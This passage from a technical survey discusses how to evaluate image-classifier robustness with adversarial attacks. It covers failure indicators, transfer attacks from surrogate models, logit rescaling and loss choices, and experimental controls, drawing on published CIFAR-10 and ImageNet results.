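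| The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | The search is stuck in a flat region | Change the loss |

The order of the checks saves work. The evaluator starts with a few images, ten in the 2021 experiments, and looks for missing or unstable gradients, since either would make a full run pointless. After repairing those, the evaluator runs the attack on all the images, checks for bugs, early stopping and failed transfer, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If the attack still fails and nothing else explains it, the evaluator runs the unlimited attack.

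In 2021, Pintor and colleagues found the third row's bug in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. The code returned the last point of the run even when an earlier one had been adversarial. In transfer tests, AutoAttack had a related problem when it found no adversarial example on the surrogate. It returned the original image, so the target was never tested on a perturbed one.

The procedure worked on defences whose original evaluations were known to be wrong. Defensive distillation, a 2016 training method that produces very large logits, had 95% adversarial accuracy in its original test on MNIST. The zero-gradient indicator fired, and replacing the softmax with logits lowered accuracy to 1%. Auto-PGD had the same problem with cross-entropy loss, which left accuracy at 99%, but switching to DLR loss lowered it to 0%. An ensemble of networks had 48% accuracy against ten steps of PGD,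 and the early-stopping indicator fired on every image. Increasing PGD to 100 steps lowered the ensemble's accuracy to 0%.

DLR wasn't always better, though. On a defence that gives nearly equal scores to unfamiliar inputs, the denominator of the DLR loss became extremely small and the attack stalled at 20%, while cross-entropy reached 2%. This is a good reason to try more than one loss.

The indicators would detect some of the failures from 2020 and miss others. The first check detects the zero gradients of a network like neural level sets, and the early-stopping check suits a network that needs more steps. But the rounded gradient at a margin of 18.73 is wrong without being zero, and a ReLU unit about to switch produces no error either. An evaluator still has to apply the fix in these cases and see whether accuracy falls.

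Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which finds known kinds of bugs but can't show that a program has none. An indicator that fires is easier to interpret than one that doesn't, but it doesn't measure the size of the error. In 2021 they ran Auto-PGD on six published defences, and on every one the attack failed for at least two of ten images even with no limit on the perturbation. Adversarial examples certainly exist in that case, because an unlimited perturbation can turn the image into a picture of something else. Pintor and colleagues called all six evaluations unreliable. That is a fair warning about the search, but failures without a limit don't show how many adversarial examples the attack missed within a perturbation limit of 8/255.

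## Testing the fixes through a surrogate model

To find out whether the fixes carry over to transfer attacks, an evaluator picks a target and a surrogate, makes one set of adversarial examples on the surrogate with the baseline attack, and makes a second set with the compensated attack. Both attacks get the same perturbation budget, the same number of gradient computations and the same number of attempts per image. The target then classifies both sets. For surrogate $s$ and target $t$, the gain from the fixes is the difference in the target's accuracy:

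$$G(s,t) = \mathrm{Acc}\big(t,\ \text{baseline on } s\big) - \mathrm{Acc}\big(t,\ \text{compensated on } s\big)$$

Whether either attack fooled the surrogate doesn't enter the formula.

In 2020 Lee and Chandrakasan made this comparison for 68 surrogate–target pairs, all trained on CIFAR-10, using PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255. They varied the regularisation in 42 of the pairs, the width in 20 and the architecture in six.

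### Seven networks attacking one another

The regularisation experiment used seven WRN-28 networks. One had no regularisation, and each of the others had a different kind: ordinary weight decay, excessive weight decay, spectral normalisation, a penalty on large input gradients, adversarial training, or orthonormal regularisation, which pushes each layer towards preserving the length of its input. Each network served as the surrogate for attacks on the other six. The table gives the 2020 results (accuracy in %) with the unregularised network as the surrogate.

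| Target's training | No attack | Baseline | Compensated | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthonormal regularisation | 93.47 | 28.04 | 13.99 | 14.05 |
| Weight decay | 93.64 | 22.57 | 9.54 | 13.03 |
| Excessive weight decay | 91.52 | 19.28 | 7.92 | 11.36 |
| Input-gradient penalty | 89.75 | 80.28 | 75.61 | 4.67 |
| Spectral normalisation | 87.34 | 77.51 | 74.78 | 2.73 |
| Adversarial training | 82.67 | 81.34 | 81.12 | 0.22 |

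The gains on the last three targets are small partly because the baseline attack had hardly affected them. The baseline attack lowered the accuracy of the network with the input-gradient penalty by 9.47 points and the compensated attack lowered it by 14.14, so the fixes increased the damage by about half. They increased it by 28% on the spectrally normalised target and by only 18% on the one with ordinary weight decay. On the adversarially trained target, even the compensated attack lowered accuracy by only 1.55 points, which is too little to show much about whether the fixes help.

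The main text of the 2020 paper reports average gains of 11.16 points with the unregularised surrogate and 2.90 with the excessive-weight-decay one, but these are for PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. In the $L_\infty$ runs described here, the gains average 7.68 and 5.34 points over the six targets. Vanishing loss weakens baseline PGD on the unregularised network far more under the $L_2$ budget than under the $L_\infty$ one, which may explain why that surrogate's gain is larger under $L_2$.

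The fixes' effect on the surrogate itself was a poor predictor of their effect on transfer. In the 2020 white-box tests with the same $L_\infty$ budget, the fixes lowered accuracy under PGD by 5.25 points on the spectrally normalised network, the most of the seven, and by 0.02 on the unregularised one. When these networks were used as surrogates, the average gain in transfer was 2.24 points with the spectrally normalised network and 7.68 with the unregularised one. Baseline PGD already fools the unregularised network on nearly every image, so the fixes could barely lower its accuracy further. But an image that only just crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross another network's, so a better perturbation could still improve transfer.

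### Which network decides when to stop

Lee and Chandrakasan don't specify whether their transfer test used the surrogate or the target to determine which images go on to the next stage of the cascade. The choice matters because using the target gives the attacker feedback from it.

Their results make it very unlikely that they used the surrogate to decide which images the later stages would attack. In 2020, a single run of baseline PGD left the unregularised surrogate classifying only 0.04% of the test images correctly, or about four in 10,000. If the later stages had changed only those four images, the target's accuracy would barely have moved, but it fell by 13.03 points on the network with weight decay.

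So either they dropped the cascade and applied the fixes together to every image, or they judged each stage on the target. In the second case, with five stages, the attacker submits up to five versions of each image and learns each time whether the target got it wrong. That is much less feedback than a query-based attack needs, but an attacker who relies on transfer alone gets none.

Giving the baseline five random starts doesn't fully correct for this. Suppose each attempt fools the target on 40% of the images. Accuracy stays at 60% if all five attempts fool the same images, but falls to $0.6^5$, or 7.8%, if they succeed independently. Five random starts of one attack tend to produce similar perturbations, while the stages of the cascade follow different gradients. The cascade could therefore beat baseline PGD even if none of its stages transfers better.

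An evaluator who wants an upper bound on the target's robustness can still count any success, since each one proves that an adversarial example exists. To measure what an attacker without feedback could do, the evaluator should choose one version of each image using only the surrogate, then submit that version to the target. Reporting the target's accuracy separately for each stage would show whether the gain comes from better perturbations or from more varied ones.

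### What the attack was, and how alike the networks were

It is also unclear which fix the 2020 results measure. According to the appendix, the transfer tests divided the logits by $T = 10$ to repair vanishing loss, instead of aiming at the runner-up class. Yet the caption for the width experiment calls the compensated attack "targeted", and the regularisation experiment used the same attack. The word is probably left over from the white-box tests, where aiming at the runner-up was the default. The choice of fix matters in a transfer test because the surrogate's runner-up may not be the target model's. Anyone repeating the experiment should run both versions.

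The seven WRN-28 networks also started training from identical weights, which may well have made their gradients more similar. The 2020 study has no group of WRN-28s with different starting weights for comparison. An attacker can often get a public dataset, but not the starting weights of someone else's network. A shared start isn't enough for transfer, though. With the adversarially trained network as the surrogate, the compensated attack left the unregularised network at 81.34% accuracy.

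The width experiment rules out a shared starting point, because networks with layers of different sizes can't start from identical weights. It used five widths of the small network, all with weight decay. In 2020, the fixes helped in all 20 pairs, by 3.07 to 6.27 points. For comparison, the WRN-28 with ordinary weight decay gave gains of 5.03 to 6.03 points on the three targets it fooled easily. The fixes therefore seem to help about as much without a shared starting point, at least for surrogates with weight decay.

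(In points, the widest surrogate gained the least. But it was also a much better surrogate to begin with, which left fewer images for the fixes to win. As a share of the images that survived the baseline attack, the average gain was 9% for the narrowest surrogate and between 12% and 14% for the other four.)

The six pairs with different architectures are a harder test. One of the networks adds batch normalisation, a layer that standardises the values passing through it. All three networks used weight decay. The accuracies (%) are from 2020.

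| Surrogate | Target | Baseline | Compensated | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small with batch normalisation | 51.61 | 47.81 | 3.80 |
| Small | WRN-28 | 65.82 | 62.48 | 3.34 |
| Small with batch normalisation | Small | 69.34 | 66.19 | 3.15 |
| Small with batch normalisation | WRN-28 | 37.96 | 31.28 | 6.68 |
| WRN-28 | Small | 78.54 | 74.23 | 4.31 |
| WRN-28 | Small with batch normalisation | 62.15 | 45.60 | 16.55 |

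Five of the gains look similar to those from the width experiment. The sixth, 16.55 points, is more than twice any of the others. It could be real, but the experiment used only one trained network of each kind and was not repeated, so this gain is weak evidence. WRN-28 is also a surprisingly poor surrogate. Adversarial examples made on the small network with batch normalisation fooled WRN-28 far more often than examples made on WRN-28 fooled the small network, so a larger network isn't automatically a better surrogate.

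### When the surrogate matters more than the fix

On the spectrally normalised target, the choice of surrogate mattered more than the fixes. Under the compensated attack in 2020, the target's accuracy was 48.71% when the surrogate had the input-gradient penalty and 79.29% when the surrogate had excessive weight decay, a difference of more than 30 points. The fixes never gained more than 3.90 points on this target. The baseline attack from the input-gradient surrogate reduced accuracy to 52.61%, at least 22 points lower than the compensated attack did from any other surrogate.

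Results for other targets vary even more with the surrogate. Under the compensated attack, the network with ordinary weight decay had 7.72% accuracy when the surrogate was orthonormal and 85.55% when it was adversarially trained. An evaluator with only the adversarially trained surrogate would have wrongly concluded that the fixes gain 0.70 points and that the target resists transfer attacks quite well.

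The input-gradient penalty and spectral normalisation both make a network less sensitive to small changes in its input, which may be why the network with the penalty is a good surrogate for the spectrally normalised one. The reverse is also true, though less strongly. Of the six surrogates, the spectrally normalised network produced the attacks that most reduced the accuracy of the network with the penalty, to 70.76%.

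Larger studies have since found a similar pattern with adversarial training. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) ran transfer and query-based attacks on ImageNet models with a budget of 4/255. Replacing ordinary surrogates with robust ones raised the success rate on robust targets by 6.42 points on average, but against an undefended ResNet-50, ordinary surrogates did better by 35.19 points. The paper also reports the cosine between surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 images, the quantity that matters in the first-order account of transfer. Robust targets' gradients were closer to those of robust surrogates than ordinary ones, even across very different architectures.

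The strongest targets were still hard to fool when a robust surrogate was used to match a robust target. GHOST, an attack that randomly varies the surrogate's skip connections (shortcuts between layers), fooled a highly robust transformer on 0.53% of images with an ordinary surrogate and 8.16% with a robust one. The best result against that target in 2024 was 12.55%, from an attack that also used feedback from the target to reweight several surrogates.

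A defence can also combine robust and ordinary parts. The 2024 comparison included an ensemble of one robust and one ordinary network that ranked second of the nine defended models under AutoAttack. Transfer attacks from ordinary surrogates were unusually effective against it, and several of them succeeded more often against it than against a network with plain adversarial training. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the ordinary network is the cause. An evaluator needs both robust and ordinary surrogates to test a target like this.

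Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how much the choice between defended and undefended surrogates changes the result. They ran nine attacks from 18 surrogates against 163 other models, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The defended models came from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. On CIFAR-10, the defended targets misclassified 12.28% of images without any attack. The best attack from an undefended surrogate raised that to 16.89%, and the best from a defended surrogate raised it to 29.47%. An evaluation that used only undefended surrogates would therefore have understated the misclassification rate under the best attack by 12.58 percentage points.

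On ImageNet, they estimate the understatement at 4.22 points. This figure comes from a game in which the attacker chooses an attack and a type of surrogate, and the defender chooses whether to deploy a defended model. The defender's best strategy is to deploy an undefended model about 12% of the time, so the figure is slightly smaller than the 4.40-point gap on defended targets alone.

These gains come from changing the surrogate, but they matter for any test of a fix. In the 2020 results, attacks from all six surrogates had almost no effect on the adversarially trained target. Lee and Chandrakasan had only one adversarially trained network in the experiment, so none of the surrogates used against it was adversarially trained. The gain of 0.22 points may therefore reflect a poor match between surrogate and target more than a useless fix.

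### How robust the surrogate should be

Fenaux and colleagues also tested whether attacks succeed more often when the surrogate is more robust. They ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by accuracy under AutoAttack, picked one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and used each of these ten as a surrogate to attack the other defended models. For all nine attacks, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. They conclude that the surrogate's robustness matters little once it has some defence. But with only ten surrogates, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. The ten models also differed in architecture and training method, which adds noise.

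Jiang and Chen ran a more controlled test in 2026. As surrogates, they used versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in the perturbation budget used during adversarial training. They attacked Swin-B, an ordinary transformer, using MI-FGSM with a budget of 16/255. MI-FGSM is a version of iterated FGSM that keeps a running sum of past gradients. They then added input diversity (random resizing and padding) to the attack. The table gives the success rates in %.

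| Surrogate's training budget | MI-FGSM | With input diversity | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 |

Here a small amount of adversarial training more than doubled the success rate, but a large amount removed nearly all of that gain. The networks with the input-gradient penalty and spectral normalisation in the 2020 study are only mildly robust, so the strong transfer from the input-gradient surrogate fits this pattern.

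Every adversarially trained surrogate in the table did better than the ordinary one, which seems to contradict the finding that ordinary surrogates work best on ordinary targets. The attack's budget is probably the reason. Djilani and colleagues used 4/255, at which a robust surrogate is hard to fool, while 16/255 is enough to fool it easily. The dataset may also matter. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, attacks made with Jiang and Chen's ordinary surrogate fooled ordinary targets on 83.9% of images, compared with 29.1% and 24.9% for their two robust surrogates. Advice about which surrogate to use therefore needs to specify the budget and the dataset.

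It also helps to check that the surrogate is still robust when the attack uses it. The LGV attack first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate. In Fenaux and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, undefended targets misclassified 95.48% of LGV's images when the surrogate was the most robust one available. With the same surrogate, none of the other eight attacks exceeded 33%. Fenaux and colleagues, like Djilani and colleagues, suspect that the extra training makes the surrogate less robust.

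### Input diversity as a test case

Like the 2020 fixes, input diversity changes the gradient that the attacker follows on the surrogate and leaves the target unchanged. It is much better studied, so it gives some idea of how far to trust a result from a few pairs of networks.

The change of sign in the table is clearer on some targets than on others. Against ViT-B, another transformer, Jiang and Chen measured effects of −0.7 and +0.1 points at training budgets of 0.5/255 and 1/255, both within sampling error. The effect was clearly negative only from 2/255 upwards. On CIFAR-10, both the benefit and the harm were smaller than on ImageNet. For the ordinary surrogate, the benefit peaked at 3.9 points when the attack resized the image on 40% of its steps and almost disappeared when it resized the image on every step. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the average effects were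 within 1.5 points of zero and the pattern didn't hold.

Jiang and Chen warn that leaving input diversity on with a robust surrogate makes the target look more robust than it is. Their ImageNet results support this only for ordinary targets, because all four main targets were ordinary. The evidence is much weaker for robust targets, which evaluators usually care about. With the same robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, input diversity lowered the success rate by 6.8 points on an ordinary target and raised it by 0.1 on a robust one. The harm also didn't appear on CIFAR-100, where all the targets were robust. So the effect of a change to the attack can depend on the target as well as the surrogate, and a gain measured on ordinary targets may not hold for defended ones.

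They also tried to predict the effect without testing on a target. Their probe measures the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's gradient at an image and its gradients at random points within 1/255 of that image. A value near 1 means the gradient is stable, so resizing has little noise to average out. They froze a threshold of 0.92 before testing seven new ImageNet surrogates, and the rule correctly predicted the direction of the effect on them. On CIFAR-100, it was right for only three of seven. Such a rule would also be useful for the 2020 fixes because it can be applied without access to the target, but it would need testing on new datasets first.

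### Controls for a transfer experiment

Large perturbations can inflate transfer results by damaging the image, so Lee and Chandrakasan's perturbation budget of 4/255 is a sensible choice. Much of the literature uses 16/255 and a single undefended surrogate, as in the image-classification benchmark by Wang and colleagues. That setup can also make it harder to see differences between attacks on a robust target. Adding a more elaborate way of averaging gradients to iterated FGSM raised its success rate from 15.7% to 70.9% on a Swin transformer, but only from 39.7% to 49.7% on an adversarially trained network.

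The same benchmark shows why attacks should be compared under equal settings. When all attacks had the same settings, three later variants of iterated FGSM averaged 31.4%, 32.3% and 36.3% success, less than the 38.3% of the plain momentum version. For the 2020 fixes, an equal comparison must count the two gradient computations used by a curvature-based start and run both attacks in the same software. Jiang and Chen found that nominally the same attack on the same pair of models succeeded on 68.6% of images in one library and 42.2% in another, because the libraries differ in their default number of steps, step size and image processing.

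In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class, and only that class counts as a success. The runner-up fix isn't targeted in this sense. General damage to an image rarely produces one particular class out of 1,000, so a targeted success is better evidence that the two models share a weakness. The evidence is weaker on CIFAR-10, where a random wrong answer would be the chosen class one time in nine. The study of shared vulnerabilities by Wang and colleagues uses a budget of 16/255 for its main targeted tests, because most attacks almost never succeed at 4/255. An evaluator may therefore need the smaller budget for untargeted attacks and the larger one for targeted attacks.

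A transfer test should use only images that every model in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack. In the 2020 study, the adversarially trained network misclassified 18.88% of images under the compensated attack from the unregularised surrogate. It had already misclassified 17.33% without any attack, so calling 18.88% a success rate would be badly misleading. Restricting the images also stops differences in ordinary accuracy from distorting the comparison between targets. The choice of images can change the size of an effect by several points, so a study should use the same set throughout.

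The test needs at least two surrogates, one trained ordinarily and one trained adversarially, preferably with the same architecture so that any difference between them comes from the training. Adding a second architecture and a separately initialised copy would show whether the gain depends on similarity to the target. No surrogate should also be a target, because that pair would be a white-box test. Jiang and Chen's code stops with an error if this happens.

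Adding more attacks to a test provides less extra evidence than it seems to, because their results can be correlated. When Jiang and Chen tested input diversity on ten attacks with the same images and models, the results were so strongly correlated that they provided about as much information as four or five independent attacks would. Similarly, 42 pairs made from seven networks are not independent, because one unusual network affects 12 of them.

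**Repeated seeds, and enough images.** Running an attack again with a new random seed measures only the randomness of the attack. It doesn't show how the result would change with other images or with newly trained networks. For the images, a paired count is enough. Let $a$ be the number of images that only the compensated attack fools, $b$ the number that only the baseline fools, and $N$ the total. Then

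$$G = \frac{a-b}{N}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{a+b}}{N}$$

when the gain is small. A gain of 0.22 points on 10,000 images is a net change of 22 images. If $a = 40$ and $b = 18$, the standard error is 0.08 points and the gain is almost three times as large. If $a = 300$ and $b = 278$, the standard error is 0.24 points and the gain could easily be chance. Lee and Chandrakasan reported only the accuracies in 2020, so there is no way to tell which case is closer to theirs.

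To support a claim about targets in general, an evaluator has to vary the targets too. Jiang and Chen found that, on images the targets classified correctly, their robust surrogate lost 6.13 points against one ImageNet target and 18.97 against another when they added input diversity. Resampling the four targets gave an average loss of 12.07 points, with a 95% interval from 7.20 to 16.94. Getting a similar interval for the 2020 fixes would require several independently trained networks of each kind.

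## Rescaling logits on the surrogate

An attacker can repair vanishing loss by dividing the logits by a constant or by aiming at the runner-up class. Which works better depends on whether the attacker can see the target's gradients or only a surrogate's. In Lee and Chandrakasan's white-box tests from 2020, PGD with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5 left their small network with 6.67% accuracy at baseline, 5.06% after dividing the logits by ten and 3.83% after aiming at the runner-up. In transfer attacks, they found that rescaling produced better adversarial examples than aiming at the runner-up, especially when the attacker can't read the target's logits. They don't explain why the order changes.

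### Is the runner-up class specific to the surrogate?

The remark about the target's logits suggests one explanation. An attacker who can read those logits knows which wrong class the target ranks second. Other attackers have to take the runner-up from the surrogate, which may rank the classes differently. Suppose that for a picture of a cat, the runner-up is "dog" on the surrogate and "frog" on the target. An attack aimed at "dog" uses its whole budget on a change that may have little effect on the target, while a rescaled attack pushes the picture away from "cat" and towards several wrong classes at once.

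The choice of class matters in white-box tests. In a 2020 test with the same network and budget, targeting the least likely class left the network with 6.85% accuracy, so the attack did slightly worse than with no fix.

For transfer, the most relevant evidence comes from targeted attacks, where only one chosen wrong class counts as a success. Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Logit Margin Matters*, made adversarial examples on ResNet-50 and counted how often DenseNet-121, a network with a different design, predicted the chosen class. With plain cross-entropy, the attack succeeded on 77.4% of images when the chosen class was ranked second, 58.6% when it was ranked tenth and 7.0% when it was ranked last of 1,000. The second-ranked class was the best target of the six ranks they tried, which suggests that the runner-up is not peculiar to the surrogate.

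This test has limitations. Weng and colleagues don't say which network ranked the classes, and if it was DenseNet-121, their attacker knew its ranking, which a real attacker would not. They also used a large budget, 16/255. ImageNet has many closely related classes, such as breeds of dog, so networks may agree on the runner-up more often there than on CIFAR-10. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that disagreement about the runner-up is the main problem.

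### Before and after the surrogate is fooled

When the gradient vanishes may explain more. An untargeted attack raises $-\log p_t$, where $t$ is the true class, and the gradient can vanish while $p_t$ is close to 1. Once the attack has succeeded, $p_t$ falls towards zero and the coefficient $p_t - 1$ on the true class's logit approaches $-1$, so the gradient is strong.

A targeted attack lowers $-\log p_k$, where $k$ is the chosen class. Each step raises the logit of $k$ with coefficient $1 - p_k$. This coefficient starts close to 1, because the network gives $k$ almost no probability, and approaches zero after the attack has succeeded, as $p_k$ nears 1. The runner-up fix uses this loss, so its gradient behaves the same way.

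| Loss that the attack uses | Gradient before the surrogate is fooled | Gradient afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on the true class | Can vanish | Strong |
| The same, with logits divided by $T$ | Usable | Strong |
| Cross-entropy on the runner-up class | Strong | Can vanish |

The last column doesn't matter in a white-box evaluation, because the attack has already succeeded. In a transfer attack, the image also has to cross the target's decision boundary, which may lie further out. The runner-up attack can lose its gradient once the image has crossed the surrogate's boundary, while the rescaled attack keeps going. That alone would make rescaling transfer better, even if the surrogate and target always agreed on the runner-up.

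Rescaling can also help on images where baseline PGD already fools the surrogate. PGD makes little progress while the loss is vanishing, so repairing the gradient early leaves more steps for moving past the decision boundary.

Weng and colleagues (2023) changed the scale without changing the class, and their results give some support to this account. When their attack aimed at the second-ranked class, dividing the logits by five raised success from 77.4% to 91.3%. But they ran hundreds of iterations, while Lee and Chandrakasan's transfer attack computed only nine gradients, so the late failure had much less time to affect it. Comparing a runner-up attack on rescaled logits with an untargeted attack at the same scale could separate the two explanations. The two attacks should transfer about equally well if timing is the problem, but the runner-up attack should still do worse if the class is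 the problem.

### Why cross-entropy stops widening the margin

The late failure follows from the form of cross-entropy. Let $h$ be the vector that enters the surrogate's last layer, and $w_i$ the weights that turn it into the logit of class $i$, so $z_i = w_i \cdot h + b_i$. The loss for the chosen class is

$$\ell_k = -\log p_k = -z_k + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its first term has gradient $-w_k$ with respect to $h$, and its second has gradient $\sum_i p_i w_i$. Since the probabilities add up to 1, we can write $w_k$ as $\sum_i p_i w_k$ and combine the two:

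$$\nabla_h \ell_k = -\sum_{i \neq k} p_i\,(w_k - w_i)$$

Each difference $w_k - w_i$ is the direction in which the chosen class gains most on rival class $i$. So cross-entropy does push the chosen class away from all its rivals, but it weights each push by that rival's current probability. When the attack succeeds, those probabilities go to zero. With a single rival and a margin $m = z_k - z_i$, the weight is

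$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

which is 0.12 at a margin of 2, 0.0025 at 6 and 0.000045 at 10.

In 2023, Weng and colleagues tracked the logits of 50 adversarial examples during attacks on ResNet-50. The logits of the chosen class and the highest-scoring other classes rose quickly in the first few iterations, as did the margin between them. The margin then levelled off at about 10, and further iterations lowered all of these logits together.

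Dividing the logits by $T$ delays this. If the attack stalls once the scaled margin reaches $v$, the real margin at that point is $vT$. For example, if the chosen class has logit 20 and its three rivals have logits 10, 8 and 5, the rivals' probabilities add up to about 0.00005 without rescaling and 0.22 with $T = 5$.

The division also changes how the weight is divided among the rivals. In the same example, the strongest rival has 88% of the rivals' combined weight at $T = 1$, and the other two have 12% and less than 1%. At $T = 5$ the shares are 49%, 33% and 18%. This second effect may matter more than the first, because the iterated attack in these experiments keeps only the sign of each gradient entry. Shrinking every weight by the same factor therefore changes nothing, unless the gradient becomes so small that rounding errors affect it. Weng and colleagues use this argument to explain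 why $T = 5$ and $T = 10$ give similar results, but it also weakens their claim that the attack stalls because the gradient is small. Momentum doesn't change this, because they used MI-FGSM, which divides each gradient by the sum of its absolute values before adding it to the running sum, so a tiny late gradient counts as much as a large early one.

### Losses that avoid the stall

Two alternatives to cross-entropy already existed. Li and colleagues proposed Po+Trip in 2020, which measures the distance between the surrogate's output and the chosen class in a curved space. As *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes it, $u$ is the vector of logits divided by the sum of their absolute values, and $v$ is the label of the chosen class, shrunk slightly so that its length is below 1. The standard distance in this space, called the Poincaré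 distance, is

$$d(u,v) = \operatorname{arccosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\,\|u-v\|_2^2}{(1-\|u\|_2^2)(1-\|v\|_2^2)}\right)$$

As one logit dominates, $\|u\|_2$ approaches 1 and the denominator shrinks, which makes the distance more sensitive to small changes. A second term, the triplet loss, pulls the output towards the chosen label and away from the true one. It compares angles, so it doesn't depend on the size of the logits.

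The logit loss of Zhao, Liu and Larson (2021) is much simpler:

$$\ell_{\text{logit}} = -z_k$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is always $-1$, however confident the surrogate is. They argued that earlier work had made targeted transfer look harder than it is, partly by stopping attacks after only a few iterations.

An unbounded loss can be a drawback if the attack has a second aim. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) added a term that rewards similar internal features in a whole image and a part of it. The term helped only a little when combined with the logit loss. The paper attributes this to the logit term growing without limit while the similarity term, a cosine, is bounded, so similarity influences the attack less and less.

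Weng and colleagues instead tried three ways of calibrating the logits in 2023:

- Temperature calibration divides every logit by a constant $T$.
- Margin calibration divides every logit by the current gap between the two largest, so there is no constant to choose. Once the chosen class leads, its scaled lead is exactly 1, and its probability can't exceed $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. The rivals always keep at least 27% of the weight.
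- Angle calibration divides each logit by the lengths of $w_i$ and $h$, which gives the cosine of the angle between them (ignoring $b_i$). The attack then maximises the cosine for the chosen class and doesn't use cross-entropy at all.

They compared these with the older losses on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 16/255 and 300 iterations. Every attack also used momentum, input diversity and gradient blurring, which imitates small shifts of the image. The table shows the percentage of images for which the target predicted the chosen class in 2023, averaged over five runs. Arrows point from surrogate to target.

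| Loss | ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 → VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | VGG-16 → DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 42.7 | 29.1 | 18.4 | 0.3 |
| Po+Trip | 54.8 | 34.7 | 15.0 | 0.5 |
| Logit loss | 71.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 13.9 |
| Temperature, $T=5$ | 77.8 | 66.1 | 47.5 | 7.8 |
| Temperature, $T=10$ | 77.0 | 66.4 | 49.3 | 11.7 |
| Margin | 76.5 | 65.7 | 47.2 | 14.5 |
| Angle | 77.2 | 65.2 | 47.8 | 0.5 |

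Rescaling adds 35 points in the first column. Most of the gap opened after the first 20 iterations, when cross-entropy had reached 27.0% and $T = 5$ had reached 33.3%, as one would expect if the trouble starts after the surrogate is fooled. Po+Trip helped on ResNet-50 but did worse than cross-entropy on DenseNet-121 and when the attacker combined three surrogates.

Pushing the margin as far as possible isn't the best policy either. In the 2023 tests from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, success rose from 42.7% at $T = 1$ to 67.7% at $T = 2$ and 77.8% at $T = 5$, then fell slowly to 72.3% at $T = 100$. That last figure is almost the same as for the logit loss, and the algebra shows why. When $T$ is very large, all $N$ classes have a scaled probability near $1/N$, and the gradient becomes

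$$\nabla_h \ell_k \approx -\frac{1}{T}\Big(w_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i\Big)$$

Weng and colleagues assume that the weight vectors average to nearly zero, which leaves a gradient of $-w_k/T$. This points in the same direction as the logit loss's gradient, $-w_k$. The logit loss is therefore roughly the high-temperature limit of cross-entropy, and it does not account for which rival classes are close. A moderate temperature avoids the stall and still gives more weight to the closest rivals. Lee and Chandrakasan's white-box results from 2020 showed a similar pattern.

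The best temperature also depends on the surrogate. With VGG-16, success on DenseNet-121 in 2023 tests rose from 7.8% at $T = 5$ to 14.5% at $T = 50$. Angle calibration failed almost completely on VGG-16, and Weng and colleagues leave the reason open. On ResNet-50, combining angle calibration with $T = 5$ raised success on DenseNet-121 to 82.4%. Some surrogates performed poorly with every loss. With Inception-v3, no single loss in the comparison exceeded 3.3% success on any of the three targets.

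Rescaling logits also helps attacks that train a network to generate perturbations for a given class rather than optimise each image separately. In 2023, training such a generator against ResNet-50 with plain cross-entropy gave an average success rate of 76.0% on four other networks, and setting $T = 5$ raised it to 90.2%.

In 2023, Weng and colleagues also tested two adversarially trained targets, using a stronger input transformation that renders the image on the surfaces of 3D objects. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the logit loss succeeded on 0.7% and 1.7% of images, $T = 5$ on 0.6% and 1.2%, and margin calibration on 0.7% and 1.2%. None of their four surrogates was adversarially trained, and rescaling didn't make up for this mismatch with the targets.

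### Margin calibration and MIFPE

Margin calibration uses the same formula as MIFPE with $t = 1$. Yu and Xu proposed MIFPE in the same year to get accurate gradients for white-box attacks. Weng and colleagues instead wanted to keep optimizing the adversarial example after it had fooled the surrogate.

The formulas could still differ in whether the gap is treated as a constant when computing the gradient. Yu and Xu treat it as one, and Weng and colleagues almost certainly do too, though they don't say so. If they didn't, the chosen class's scaled lead over the runner-up would always be 1 once it was ahead, so the gradient would not push the two apart. The attack could even lower its loss by narrowing the gap, since dividing by a smaller gap increases the scaled distance to the remaining classes. That is hard to reconcile with Weng and colleagues' results, or with their statement that the margin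 and temperature calibrations have very similar gradient directions.

The two groups studied images on opposite sides of the decision boundary. Yu and Xu (2023) exclude images that the network already misclassifies, because a white-box attack on them has succeeded. The late stall that Weng and colleagues describe happens only on images that the surrogate already misclassifies. The same formula can have opposite effects in the two cases. When an image is still correctly classified by a margin of 0.2, the formula multiplies its logits by five, which concentrates the gradient on the runner-up class. When an image is past the surrogate's boundary by a margin of 20, the formula divides its logits by 20, which spreads the gradient over many competing classes.

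The coincidence does show that softmax becomes too flat to guide an attack whenever one class leads by a wide margin, whether it is the true class or the target class, and that fixing the scaled margin at 1 solves the problem in both cases. An evaluator who has MIFPE code can probably reuse it for targeted transfer, and Yu and Xu even define a targeted version of the method.

The 2023 measurements suggest that numerical errors did not limit transfer. The margin levelled off at about 10, well below the values at which rounding (about 16.6) and underflow (about 103) become a problem in single precision. Running the same attack in double precision would settle the question, since the margin should still level off if rounding isn't the cause.

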